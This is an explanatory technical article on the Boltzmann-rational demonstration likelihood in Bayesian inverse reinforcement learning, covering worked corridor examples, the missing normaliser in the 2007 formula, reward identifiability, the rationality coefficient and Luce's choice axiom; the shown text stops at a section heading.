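# The Boltzmann-rational demonstration likelihood in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

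## Inferring a reward from imperfect demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, a number for how good each situation is, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. In the inverse problem, an observer has a record of behaviour, such as a driver's turns or a poker player's bets, and tries to recover the reward behind it. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning produces a probability distribution over possible rewards. To compute it, the observer needs a likelihood, a formula for how probable each recorded action would be if the agent (the demonstrator) had a given reward. The standard choice is the Boltzmann-rational likelihood, under which the demonstrator is more likely to choose better actions than worse ones but can always err.

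*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) introduced the Bayesian version for two uses. The first is learning a reward that is interesting in itself. For example, a poker program plays better against a flawed human once it has learned how that person values money or certain hands. The second is apprenticeship learning, in which a machine learns how to act by watching an expert. Learning the expert's reward, rather than only copying the expert's actions, also lets the machine compute new behaviour when the environment changes.

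### States, actions and optimal Q-values

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states $S$ that an agent can be in and a set of actions $A$ that it can take. A transition function gives the probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The process is called "Markov" because this probability depends only on the current state and action. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$. The reward function $R$ assigns a number to each state or to each state and action. Ramachandran and Amir define it on states only, because demonstrations usually carry little information about the worth of individual actions and they want to avoid overfitting. In the inverse problem, the observer knows all of these except $R$ and, in some versions, $T$.

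A policy is a rule for choosing actions, either one fixed action per state or a probability for each. The value of a policy in a state is the expected discounted total of rewards from that state onwards. At least one policy does as well as or better than every other policy in every state, and any such policy is optimal. The optimal Q-value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected discounted total for an agent that takes action $a$ now, good idea or not, and acts optimally ever after. It satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

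$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

In words, an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. Given $R$, the equation has exactly one solution for $Q^*$, but finding it means solving the whole planning problem. Recovering $R$ from $Q^*$ takes much less computation, because it only requires moving the last term to the other side. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar et al., 2026) uses this one-to-one correspondence to avoid repeated planning.

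A walker in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5, can step left or right, and a step into an end wall changes nothing. The reward is 1 per time step in cell 5 and 0 elsewhere, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Staying in cell 5 forever has value $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$, so cell 4 has value 9, cell 3 has 8.1, and cell 2 has 7.29. From cell 3, a step right has Q-value $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$ and a step left has $0.9 \times 7.29 \approx 6.56$. The action gap in cell 3 is therefore about 1.54. It is small compared with the values themselves because the Q-value of the left step is calculated as if the walker turns round at once and loses only two moves.

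### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even flawless demonstrations do not determine the reward. An all-zero reward makes every policy optimal, so it is always a possible solution, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes. Any constant reward has the same problem.

Ramachandran and Amir give a less trivial example with four states. In state $s_1$ the optimal action leads back to $s_1$ with probability 0.4 and to $s_2$ or $s_3$ with probability 0.3 each, and the agent's policy keeps returning to $s_1$. The agent may value $s_1$ itself, or it may return there for the chance of reaching $s_2$ or $s_3$, and all three explanations of the policy are reasonable. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) state more generally that the reward is not identifiable even from perfect information about optimal behaviour.

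Earlier work dealt with this by adding a criterion for picking one reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, first characterised the set of all rewards that make a given policy optimal, then derived algorithms that choose from it. The Bayesian approach keeps the whole set of candidates and gives each one a weight. Write $D$ for the demonstrations, a list of observed state-action pairs. Bayes' rule is then

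$$P(R \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(D)} \;\propto\; P(D \mid R)\,P(R)$$

The left side is the posterior, the probability of a reward after the observer has seen the demonstrations. $P(R)$ is the prior, its probability beforehand, and $P(D \mid R)$ is the likelihood. The denominator $P(D)$ is the same for every reward, so it does not affect how they compare. The prior can be flat over a bounded range, or a Gaussian or Laplace distribution centred on zero if most states probably have negligible reward. The posterior rarely has a closed form, so Ramachandran and Amir sampled from it with a Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithm, a random walk over rewards that spends time at each in proportion to its posterior probability.

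Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the highest average value under the posterior is the one that is optimal for the posterior's mean reward, which may differ from its most probable reward. This holds because a fixed policy's value is linear in the reward, so its value under the mean reward equals its average value over the posterior. They also showed that Ng and Russell's algorithm is a special case of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. When the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known, the algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior.

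The likelihood itself has several factors. The probability of a recorded trajectory is the probability $\rho_0(s_1)$ of its starting state, times the probability of each action and each transition along the way:

$$P(D \mid R) = \rho_0(s_1) \prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t, R)\; T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The starting state and the transitions belong to the environment and do not depend on $R$, so their factors cancel from the numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule. The observer therefore learns about the reward only from $P(a \mid s, R)$, the model of how the demonstrator chooses.

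### One slip by a perfect demonstrator

The simplest model assumes that the demonstrator always takes an optimal action and breaks ties at random. Suppose the walker in the corridor wants to be in cell 5. She starts in cell 2, steps right, steps left by mistake, and then steps right three times to reach her goal. The observer considers three reward functions, equally probable at the start: one that is positive only in cell 5, one that is positive only in cell 1, and one that is zero everywhere.

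If the reward is in cell 5, a perfect walker never steps left from cell 3. That step has probability zero, so the whole walk does too, and later faultless walks cannot raise it because they only multiply zero. If the reward is in cell 1, the first step already has probability zero. If the reward is zero everywhere, both directions are equally good, so each step has probability 1/2 and the five-step walk has probability 1/32. The observer therefore becomes certain that the reward is zero everywhere.

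The same model would have worked well without the slip. A clean three-step walk has probability 1 if the reward is in cell 5 and only 1/8 if there is no reward, so Bayes' rule already penalises the all-zero reward for being compatible with every walk. The model fails because it treats errors as impossible. Adding more candidate rewards helps little, because any that the slip doesn't rule out must make left and right *exactly* equal in cell 3.

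### The Boltzmann-rational likelihood

Ramachandran and Amir wanted a method that did not need an infallible demonstrator. They assumed that the demonstrator tries to maximise total reward and follows a policy that stays the same over time, and they used the second assumption to justify multiplying the probabilities of separate actions. Maximising total reward amounts to choosing the action with the highest $Q^*$ in each state, so they argued that the demonstrator is more likely to take $a$ in state $s$ when $Q^*(s,a)$ is larger, and that this tendency should be stronger the more the observer trusts the demonstrator's skill. They made the probability of a state-action pair proportional to $\exp(\alpha Q^*(s,a))$, where $\alpha$ is the degree of trust, but left the normalising constant unspecified.

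The paper's argument supports a probability that rises with $Q^*$, but not the exponential form in particular. The paper defends that form only briefly, on the grounds that the distribution fits the assumptions and "is easy to reason with".

Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on randomly generated decision processes with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of artificial demonstrator. One had learned its policy by trial and error, with the learning rate set so that it came close to the optimum without reaching it. The other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Neither chose its actions according to the exponential formula, yet the inferred rewards and policies were closer to the truth than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm. This is modest evidence that the method can work when the formula misdescribes the demonstrator's errors, because both demonstrators were nearly optimal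 and Ng and Russell's algorithm was built for optimal behaviour.

In its present standard form the likelihood is

$$P(D \mid R) = \prod_{(s,a) \in D} \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{b \in A} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,b)\big)}$$

The probability of the demonstrations $D$ given the reward $R$ is a product with one factor for every observed pair of a state $s$ and an action $a$. The numerator of each factor is $e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the optimal Q-value of the action the demonstrator took. The denominator, or normaliser, is the sum of $e^{\beta Q^*(s,b)}$ over every action $b$ available in that state, which makes the probabilities of all the actions add up to one. The reward affects the likelihood only through $Q^*$, which the observer must recompute for each candidate reward.

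The rationality coefficient $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the demonstrator favours better actions. When $\beta$ is near 0, the choices are almost random. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the demonstrator approaches a perfect one, who always chooses an optimal action. The name "Boltzmann-rational" comes from the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics, which has the same exponential form. Methods published in 2026 still use this formula, including the Q-based variational method of Bajgar and colleagues.

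With $\beta = 1$, a walker who wants to reach cell 5 steps right from cell 3 with probability 0.82 and left with probability 0.18. Applied to the five recorded steps, the two models give these results:

| Reward | Likelihood, perfect demonstrator | Posterior | Likelihood, Boltzmann-rational, $\beta = 1$ | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays in cell 5 | 0 | 0% | 0.079 | 71% |
| Pays in cell 1 | 0 | 0% | 0.0007 | 0.6% |
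| Pays nothing | 0.031 | 100% | 0.031 | 28% |

The slip still counts against the true reward, but only by a finite amount, so later evidence can outweigh it. One more walk from cell 2 straight to cell 5 raises the odds of the true reward over the all-zero reward from about 2.5:1 to about 11:1.

This formula contains three modelling choices that do not follow from Bayes' rule, and a researcher can change each one independently.

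The fraction, known as a softmax, makes errors less likely the more reward they lose. It describes a person who has trouble telling two similar options apart better than it describes a person whose finger slips on the controls once in every twenty steps, whatever is at stake.

The fraction uses optimal Q-values, which are computed as if every later action will be optimal, even though the same formula gives the demonstrator a chance of erring at each later step. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) keeps the softmax and the product but computes its Q-values by soft value iteration, which replaces the exact maximum in the Bellman equation with a smoothed one.

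The likelihood is a product over state-action pairs, so it treats each pair as independent evidence once the Q-values are fixed. If a driver misreads a sign and follows the wrong road through ten junctions, the likelihood treats that one mistake as ten independent mistakes.

Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list other models of the demonstrator: maximum-entropy models, in which the probability of a whole trajectory grows exponentially with its total reward; models of a rational demonstrator with sparse deviations; and explicit models of human irrationality. Each gives a different $P(D \mid R)$, but Bayes' rule applies as before.

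## From action values to probabilities: the softmax, its normaliser and the rationality coefficient

Suppose that a demonstrator stands in a state with two actions, left and right, and that an observer considers only two rewards. Reward A gives left an optimal Q-value of 2 and right a value of 1. Reward B gives left 1 and right 2. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of a step left under reward A is

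$$P(\text{left} \mid A) = \frac{e^{2}}{e^{2} + e^{1}} = \frac{e}{e+1} \approx 0.73$$

and under reward B it is about 0.27. The first probability is exactly $e \approx 2.72$ times the second. By Bayes' rule, an observer who began with even odds and sees one step left now has odds of $e:1$ in favour of A, which is a posterior probability of 73%. Each further step left multiplies the odds by $e$, and each step right divides them by $e$. Ten steps left and eight steps right therefore count for as much as two steps left. That may look odd, but neither A nor B allows for a demonstrator who doesn't care which way she goes.

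With $\beta = 2$, the factor for each step is $e^2 \approx 7.39$. The table gives the posterior probability of reward A for three values of $\beta$.

| Steps left minus steps right | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 3 | 82% | 95% | 99.8% |

One step at $\beta = 2$ moves the observer as far as two steps at $\beta = 1$, so $\beta$ sets the weight of each observation. The same holds for any two actions $a$ and $b$ in any state, because dividing one softmax probability by the other removes the denominator:

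$$\ln \frac{P(a \mid s, R)}{P(b \mid s, R)} = \beta\,\big[Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,b)\big]$$

The logarithm of the odds between two actions (the log-odds) is $\beta$ times the action gap.

### The missing sum in the 2007 formula

In the example both rewards have the same denominator, $e^2 + e$, so it cancels from the odds and the observer could have left it out. Usually the denominators differ. Take a reward C under which left is worth 7 and right 6.9. The softmax gives left a probability of 0.52 under C because the two values are nearly equal, so one step left favours A over C by about 1.4 to 1. Without the denominators, the same step would favour C by $e^5$ (about 148) to 1, only because all of C's values are larger.

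Ramachandran and Amir put a factor $1/Z_i$ in front of the exponential for one state-action pair and a factor $1/Z$ in front of the product for all pairs, but they did not say which possibilities $Z$ sums over. Read literally, their formula gives the probability of a *pair*, so the sum would run over all states and actions together. Being in a state that is poor under some reward would then count as evidence against that reward. The walker in the corridor did not choose to start in cell 2, but starting there would by itself make it less probable that she wants to be in cell 5. Summing over only the actions in the current state avoids this.

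Either sum contains Q-values and therefore changes with the reward. Ramachandran and Amir nevertheless merged $Z$ with $P(D)$, which is the same for every reward, into a single constant. They argued that this constant doesn't matter because their sampler only compares the posterior at two rewards. That holds for $P(D)$, but $Z$ does not cancel in the comparison. Their proof that the sampler converges quickly also uses the sum of Q-values without $Z$.

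Without its normaliser, the likelihood can favour one reward function over another that predicts the same behaviour. Suppose we add 0.1 to the reward of every state, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The demonstrator collects the extra 0.1 at each step whatever she does, so her behaviour stays the same, but every Q-value rises by $0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + \dots = 1$. With $\beta = 1$, the unnormalised likelihood rises by a factor of $e$ for each observed state-action pair, or $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) for ten pairs.

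The data do not limit this effect. Raising the reward of a state never lowers any optimal Q-value, so the sum of Q-values is largest when every state has the largest reward the prior allows. Under a flat prior between $-R_{max}$ and $R_{max}$, the most probable reward would be $R_{max}$ everywhere, whatever the demonstrator did, and under that reward every policy is optimal. The 2007 paper does not describe how its program computed the likelihood. Its experiments recovered rewards fairly well, so the program may have included a sum that is missing from the printed formula.

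The convergence proof needs only a small correction. It shows that the number of sampling steps grows roughly as $N^2$, where $N$ is the number of states, provided that the log posterior varies by no more than a fixed amount over the range of rewards. Without the normaliser, each observed state-action pair can change the log posterior by at most $2\alpha R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $\alpha$ is the paper's symbol for $\beta$. Normalising over the actions in each state raises this limit to $4\alpha R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$. This worsens the bound on the number of steps by a constant factor, but the bound still grows as $N^2$.

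Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rewrote the likelihood with an explicit sum over the actions in each state, and this is now the standard form. Adding the same amount $k$ to the Q-value of every action in a state multiplies the numerator and each term of the denominator by $e^{\beta k}$, which cancels. The demonstrations therefore carry no information about the common level of the Q-values in a state. An observer who does not know this level will usually make similar errors about the value of each action, so the variational method of Bajgar and colleagues tracks the correlations between Q-values as well as the uncertainty of each.

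The sum takes almost no computation once the Q-values are available, but computing them can take a long time. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, estimated that one posterior sample for an Atari video game takes more than ten hours of training with the standard likelihood. They instead modelled which of two trajectories a person prefers. The normaliser then has only two terms, each depending on one trajectory's total reward, and a laptop produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes.

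### Different rewards with the same choice probabilities

The softmax cancels any amount that all the actions in a state share, even if the amount differs from one state to the next. Some changes to a reward have exactly this effect on its Q-values. The best known is potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ as follows:

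$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent receives $\gamma\Phi(s')$ for arriving in $s'$ and pays $\Phi(s')$ when she leaves it one step later. The discount makes these two amounts equal in present value, so they cancel. Only the payment for leaving the first state remains, and it is the same for every action:

$$Q'^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

All action gaps stay the same, and so do the choice probabilities for any $\beta$. The extra 0.1 per step is a special case, with $\Phi = -1$ in every state. In tasks that end, $\Phi$ must be zero in the final state, so a constant bonus can make an agent delay finishing to collect more of it.

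If we set $\Phi(s)$ to the optimal value of each cell, the walker no longer earns 1 per step in cell 5. Instead, she earns nothing for a step right and loses 0.66, 1.39, 1.54, 1.71 or 0.90 for a step left from cells 1 to 5 respectively. A walker with the original reward wants to be in cell 5, while one with the new reward doesn't care where she is but dislikes stepping left. At every value of $\beta$, the two walkers have the same probability of taking any given step, so we can't tell them apart from any number of recorded walks.

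In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which rewards remain possible after unlimited data. For a known $\beta$, the Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and S'-redistribution. S'-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. It also allows any reward for transitions that cannot happen.

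We can use the log-odds identity to show that nothing else remains. If two rewards produce the same choice probabilities at the same $\beta$, they produce the same action gaps, so in each state their Q-values differ by the same amount $D(s)$ for every action. By the Bellman equation, their average rewards then differ by $D(s)$ minus the discounted average of $D(s')$, which is potential shaping with $\Phi = -D$.

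The reward format affects how much ambiguity is left. Ramachandran and Amir let the reward depend only on the current state, which rules out most potential functions because the added term cannot depend on the action. In the corridor, $\Phi$ must therefore be equal in all five cells. If the observer knows $\beta$ and that the reward depends only on the cell, unlimited data determine the reward up to an added constant and rule out the walker who dislikes left steps.

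The remaining ambiguity can matter a great deal if the environment changes. Suppose a new door in the end wall of cell 1 leads straight to cell 5. A walker in cell 2 who wants cell 5 should now turn round, because the door gets her there in two steps instead of three. A walker who only dislikes stepping left should keep going right. The old recordings could not separate the two because nobody could move from cell 1 to cell 5. If the observer keeps the shaped reward as a function of the landing cell too, the step through the door has a reward of about 2.44, and a walker following the shaped reward again goes through it. If the observer has stored only one number for each cell and action, that information is lost. Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this for rewards that depend on the landing state: wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones,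 any average reward is possible under some reward function that fits the old data perfectly.

Errors make the demonstrations more informative. If a walker always steps right from cell 3, we learn only that right is better. If the walker steps right 82% of the time, we also learn how much better, because at $\beta = 1$ the log-odds of stepping right equal the action gap of 1.54. For a perfect demonstrator, Skalse and colleagues found a wider class of rewards that cannot be distinguished from the data, namely all those with the same optimal actions. They also warned, in discussing comparisons between trajectories, that such results depend heavily on unlimited data and on the exact structure of the noise. If the walker's 18% of wrong steps come from clumsiness, the log-odds do not measure the action gap.

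### Reward scale and the rationality coefficient

The theorem of Skalse and colleagues takes $\beta$ as given, and multiplying the reward by a constant is not among the changes it allows. When $\beta$ is known, scaling up the reward widens the gaps between Q-values and makes errors rarer, which the observer can detect. If $\beta$ is unknown, the data can determine only the product $\beta R$, not the scale of $R$. This is because multiplying $R$ by $c > 0$ multiplies every Q-value by $c$, so $cR$ with $\beta/c$ gives the same probabilities as $R$ with $\beta$. For example, Q-values of 20 and 10 with $\beta = 0.1$ predict the same behaviour as 2 and 1 with $\beta = 1$.

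The observer cannot tell a demonstrator who has no preferences from one who has strong preferences but chooses at random, because the product of the rationality coefficient and the action values is zero in both cases.

A value of $\beta$ therefore means little unless the scale of the reward is also known. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that earlier papers used values between 25 and 500 for demonstrations by an expert. Other researchers leave the coefficient out, which amounts to setting it to 1. Because the rewards had different scales, these values can't be compared directly as measures of how much researchers trusted their demonstrators. Brown and Niekum's reward was a weighted sum of features, and they fixed its scale by requiring the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1. They needed this to bound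 how much reward a learned policy would lose, since that loss could be arbitrarily large if the reward could grow freely.

The trade-off between scale and $\beta$ also affects the convergence theorem of Ramachandran and Amir, which holds for rewards no larger than about $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of states. They call this no real restriction, because one can rescale the inferred reward afterwards without changing the optimal policy. But limiting the size of the rewards does change the posterior. Sampling rewards of size $1/N$ with a fixed coefficient is the same as sampling rewards of size 1 with a coefficient $N$ times smaller. For a thousand states, this treats the demonstrator as a thousand times less reliable. Raising the coefficient to compensate makes the theorem's bound on the running time grow exponentially with $N$.

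The second appears in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022). One of its propositions is that, if a person always chooses optimally, the true reward maximises the likelihood whatever value of $\beta$ the observer assumes. The proof compares the options available to the person under the true reward, but showing that this reward maximises the likelihood requires comparing it with other rewards. Doubling the true reward doubles the gaps between the options' values and makes an optimal choice more probable, so the doubled reward has a higher likelihood. The proposition can hold only if the candidates exclude larger multiples of the true reward and any other reward that separates the options more widely.

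A prior on the size of rewards favours one of the pairs $(R, \beta)$ and $(cR, \beta/c)$ over the other. Because this preference comes from the prior, more data will not correct it. This does no harm if the observer only wants a policy, since $R$ and $cR$ have the same optimal policies. The scale matters when the observer adds the inferred reward to another objective, or compares how strongly two people want something.

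### Choosing a value for $\beta$

From cell 3 of the corridor, the probability of stepping right rises from 50% at $\beta = 0$ to 82% at $\beta = 1$ and 99% at $\beta = 3$, and it approaches 100% as $\beta$ grows.

At $\beta = 0$, every reward explains the data equally well, so the posterior equals the prior. Ghosal and colleagues showed that as the assumed $\beta$ grows, the posterior concentrates on rewards under which the person's choice was the best option available. If several options tie for best under a reward, that reward's weight is divided by the number of tied options. A very large $\beta$ therefore brings back the problem that one mistaken choice can rule out the true reward.

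A moderate $\beta$ also has a drawback, because it leaves some probability on rewards under which the observed actions were wrong. Choi and Kim illustrated this with a chain of five states, a true reward of 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end, and data containing only optimal actions. The observer already knew the three middle rewards and had a prior centred on the true values of the other two. Even so, the posterior mean made the wrong action optimal in the leftmost state. Ramachandran and Amir had recommended the mean because it gives the best policy on average over the posterior. Choi and Kim preferred the single most probable reward, because the many rewards inconsistent with the data do not shift it.

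Most researchers choose $\beta$ in advance. Ramachandran and Amir included it as an unknown in the diagram of their model, but remarked in a footnote that it would be simpler to treat it as a plain parameter. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), in which the observer chooses the situations where the expert gives the next demonstration, also treats $\beta$ as a hyperparameter. In this kind of work, $\beta$ also affects which demonstrations the observer asks for, because the expected information from a demonstration depends on how reliable the expert is.

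### Estimating $\beta$ from behaviour

If the observer knows the reward, estimating $\beta$ is straightforward. With the Q-values fixed, the most likely $\beta$ is the one that satisfies

$$\sum_i \Big[ Q^*(s_i,a_i) - \sum_b P_\beta(b \mid s_i)\, Q^*(s_i,b) \Big] = 0$$

The first term is the value of the action the demonstrator took, and the second is the average value of the actions available in that state, weighted by the model's probabilities. The estimate is the $\beta$ at which the model's choices have the same average value as hers. Suppose she chooses twenty times between two actions whose values differ by 1, and picks the better one eighteen times. The model must then assign the better action a probability of 0.9, which gives $\beta = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$.

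If she gets all twenty right, no finite $\beta$ satisfies the equation, so the estimate is infinite. A short run of good luck would make the observer treat her as infallible. A prior on $\beta$ prevents this. With a prior density proportional to $e^{-\beta}$, the most probable value after twenty correct choices is $\ln 19 \approx 2.9$.

Choi and Kim (2014), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this prior, a special case of the gamma distribution, for the harder problem in which the reward is also unknown. They searched for the most probable combination of reward and coefficient by following the gradient of the posterior. When the demonstrations were optimal, the estimated coefficient was far above the usual value of 1. They also tested demonstrators who picked at random among all actions whose Q-values were within some tolerance of the best. With the coefficient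 fixed at 1, the standard Bayesian method did best at one intermediate tolerance and worse on either side. The hierarchical method outperformed it at every tolerance, though some of the improvement may come from also learning the prior on the reward from the data.

The coefficient $\beta$ trades off fully against reward scale here too. The prior on $\beta$, which has a mean of 1, and the prior on the reward together determine how much of the product $\beta R$ is attributed to the demonstrator's skill and how much to the strength of its preferences. The estimate "far above 1" therefore describes the demonstrator only when read together with the reward estimated alongside it.

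Ghosal and colleagues avoided the joint problem by calibrating first. They gave a person a known reward, recorded how well she pursued it, and computed the most likely $\beta$, which they then used to infer unknown rewards from the same person. In their simulations, twenty pieces of feedback on four known rewards were enough for inference nearly as good as with the true $\beta$. In a grid-world study, each of seven people gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards, and $\beta$ for each reward was estimated from the other four. Overestimating $\beta$ did more harm than underestimating it.

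Calibration only works if people can adopt a reward on request, as Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge. It also assumes that the coefficient stays the same from one reward to another, which Ghosal and colleagues tested on simulated people with systematic biases. The fitted $\beta$ hardly varied between rewards for those who give too little weight to the future, but it varied much more for those who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. The fitted $\beta$ also depends on the scale of the reward. A person who tries to collect red squares probably makes the same mistakes whether the instructions value a red square at 1 point or 10, yet the fitted $\beta$ will be ten times smaller in the second case. Using this $\beta$ for an unknown reward assumes that the unknown reward is in the same units as the calibration reward.

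### Several people, kinds of feedback and moments in time

Choi and Kim's hierarchical model has one coefficient for the whole data set, so when they applied it to 1,861 trips by 20 San Francisco taxis, all the drivers shared one level of reliability. When several demonstrators want the same thing, an observer can learn more by giving each their own coefficient. Suppose that, in the same state, one demonstrator steps left 90% of the time and another 75%. Their log-odds are $\ln 9$ and $\ln 3$, and since the gap in action values is the same for both, the first demonstrator's $\beta$ is exactly twice the second's. The reward scale cancels, so the data determine the ratio but not either value alone. The ratio should also be the same in every other state. If it is not, the two people differ in more than their reliability, or the model is wrong.

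*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) analyses a baseline with a shared reward and a separate coefficient for each demonstrator. The observer sets the coefficients before fitting the reward, possibly from declared levels of suboptimality, rather than estimating them. Demonstrators with the same declared level get the same coefficient. The baseline uses soft values in place of $Q^*$, and because soft values depend on $\beta$, the ratio of log-odds no longer exactly equals the ratio of the coefficients. Brown and Niekum mention a method by Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014) that estimates reliability from many demonstrations of differing quality, but leave open whether it would work with only a few demonstrations of similar quality. A model can also give each action its own reliability, which helps when a person is usually careful but sometimes makes a large mistake.

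The same person may be more reliable at one task than at another. For example, steering a robot is harder than saying which of two recorded trajectories looks better. Ghosal and colleagues therefore estimated a separate coefficient for each kind of feedback. They also found that, even when all kinds share the same $\beta$, demonstrations are more informative if that value is high and comparisons are more informative if it is low. A demonstrator chooses among everything she could do, so if she chooses almost at random, her actions will often be uninformative. In a comparison, the observer selects both options and can leave out the uninformative ones.

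Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also uses comparisons, training a language model on people's choices between pairs of its answers. The probability of preferring one answer follows the same formula, with the difference between two rewards in place of the action gap. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes changing $\beta$ to reduce the influence of cognitive biases on the learned reward. The log-odds identity suggests this could work because the log-odds between two candidate rewards move less when $\beta$ is low. Giving a suspect comparison a low $\beta$ therefore reduces its weight without discarding it.

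The coefficient might also change over time. Ramachandran and Amir assumed that the demonstrator's policy is fixed and explicitly excluded one who is exploring. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption of a fixed policy. Its demonstrator is still learning what is good, so she chooses by her current estimate of the rewards or Q-values, which approaches the truth over time. The paper keeps $\beta$ constant and notes that Boltzmann rationality does not by itself describe learning or exploration, though a $\beta$ that grows without limit could describe exploration. An observer who sees a demonstrator improve could therefore explain it in two ways. Her knowledge may be growing at a constant $\beta$, or she may have known what was good from the start and be choosing more consistently. Her early mistakes are evidence about the true reward in the second case, but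 in the first they may reflect only her false beliefs.

### Shorter time steps make the same $\beta$ look more random

The meaning of $\beta$ also depends on how often the demonstrator makes a choice. In the corridor, a wrong step from cell 3 delays the walker's arrival in cell 5 by two steps. The gap is the value lost to this delay, $8.1 \times (1 - 0.9^2) \approx 1.54$. Suppose that each of these steps takes a second, and now let the walker choose ten times per second and move a tenth of a cell each time. The task stays the same if the discount is still 0.9 per second and staying in cell 5 forever is still worth 10. A wrong step from the same spot now delays her by only 0.2 seconds, and the gap falls to $8.1 \times (1 - 0.9^{0.2}) \approx 0.17$.

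With $\beta = 1$, the probability of a step in the right direction falls from 82% to 54%, and the walker's average progress from that spot drops from 0.65 cells per second to 0.08. Her goal, her $\beta$ and the corridor are unchanged, but the model now predicts that she wanders almost at random. This happens in general because a single wrong action lasting a hundredth of a second, followed by optimal behaviour, reduces the return very little. As the steps get shorter, the gaps between action values shrink in proportion to step length, and the choice probabilities approach those of random choice.

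A real walker who heads straight for cell 5 moves at the same speed however often she is recorded. In one second she takes ten steps in the right direction, and the model with $\beta = 1$ gives this a probability of about 0.2%. An observer will therefore estimate a much larger $\beta$ from the faster recording than from the slower one.

Multiplying $\beta$ by about 9 brings the probability of stepping the right way back to 82%, but the walk as a whole still differs. In the slow version, each choice has an 18% chance of sending the walker the wrong way for a full second. In the fast version, that would take ten wrong steps in a row, which has a probability of about 3 in 100 million because the model treats each step as a separate choice. No value of $\beta$ makes the two versions agree, since a one-second mistake is one choice in the slow version and ten in the fast one.

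## Why the form is exponential: Luce's choice rule, random utility and quantal response

Ramachandran and Amir chose the exponential because it fitted their assumptions and was convenient. They also compared the likelihood to the Boltzmann distribution from physics, with the sum of Q-values as the energy and $1/\alpha$ as the temperature, but this comparison does not explain why a person's errors should follow the formula.

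Many other formulas also favour better actions, and do so more strongly for a more skilled demonstrator. In cell 3 of the corridor, the softmax with $\beta = 1$ gives a step to the right a probability of 82%. Probabilities proportional to the Q-values would give it 55%, and probabilities proportional to their squares would give it 60%. Higher powers make the demonstrator more reliable, so the power can measure skill just as $\beta$ does. Older work in psychology and economics gives better reasons for preferring the exponential, as well as the best-known objection to it.

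### Luce's choice axiom

The psychologist Duncan Luce set out the main argument in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959). His axiom relates a person's choice probabilities across different menus. If a customer chooses coffee with probability 0.5, tea with 0.3 and milk with 0.2, and the milk runs out, the axiom implies that she will choose coffee with probability $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ and tea with 0.375. Coffee is still five-thirds as likely as tea.

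In general, let $T$ be a menu and $S$ a smaller menu inside it. The probability of choosing $a$ from $T$ must equal the probability that the choice from $T$ falls somewhere in $S$, times the probability of choosing $a$ from $S$ alone:

$$P_T(a) = P_T(S)\; P_S(a)$$

Now let $T$ contain every option there is, write $v(a)$ for $P_T(a)$, and divide both sides by $P_T(S)$:

$$P_S(a) = \frac{v(a)}{\sum_{b \in S} v(b)}$$

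Each option therefore has one positive number, and its probability of being chosen from any menu is its share of that menu's total. Only the ratios between the numbers matter, because multiplying them all by the same positive constant leaves the probabilities unchanged. The derivation assumes that no probability is exactly 0 or 1, which excludes a perfect demonstrator.

The ratio $v(a)/v(b)$ does not depend on what else is on the menu. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives.

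### From a positive scale to an exponential

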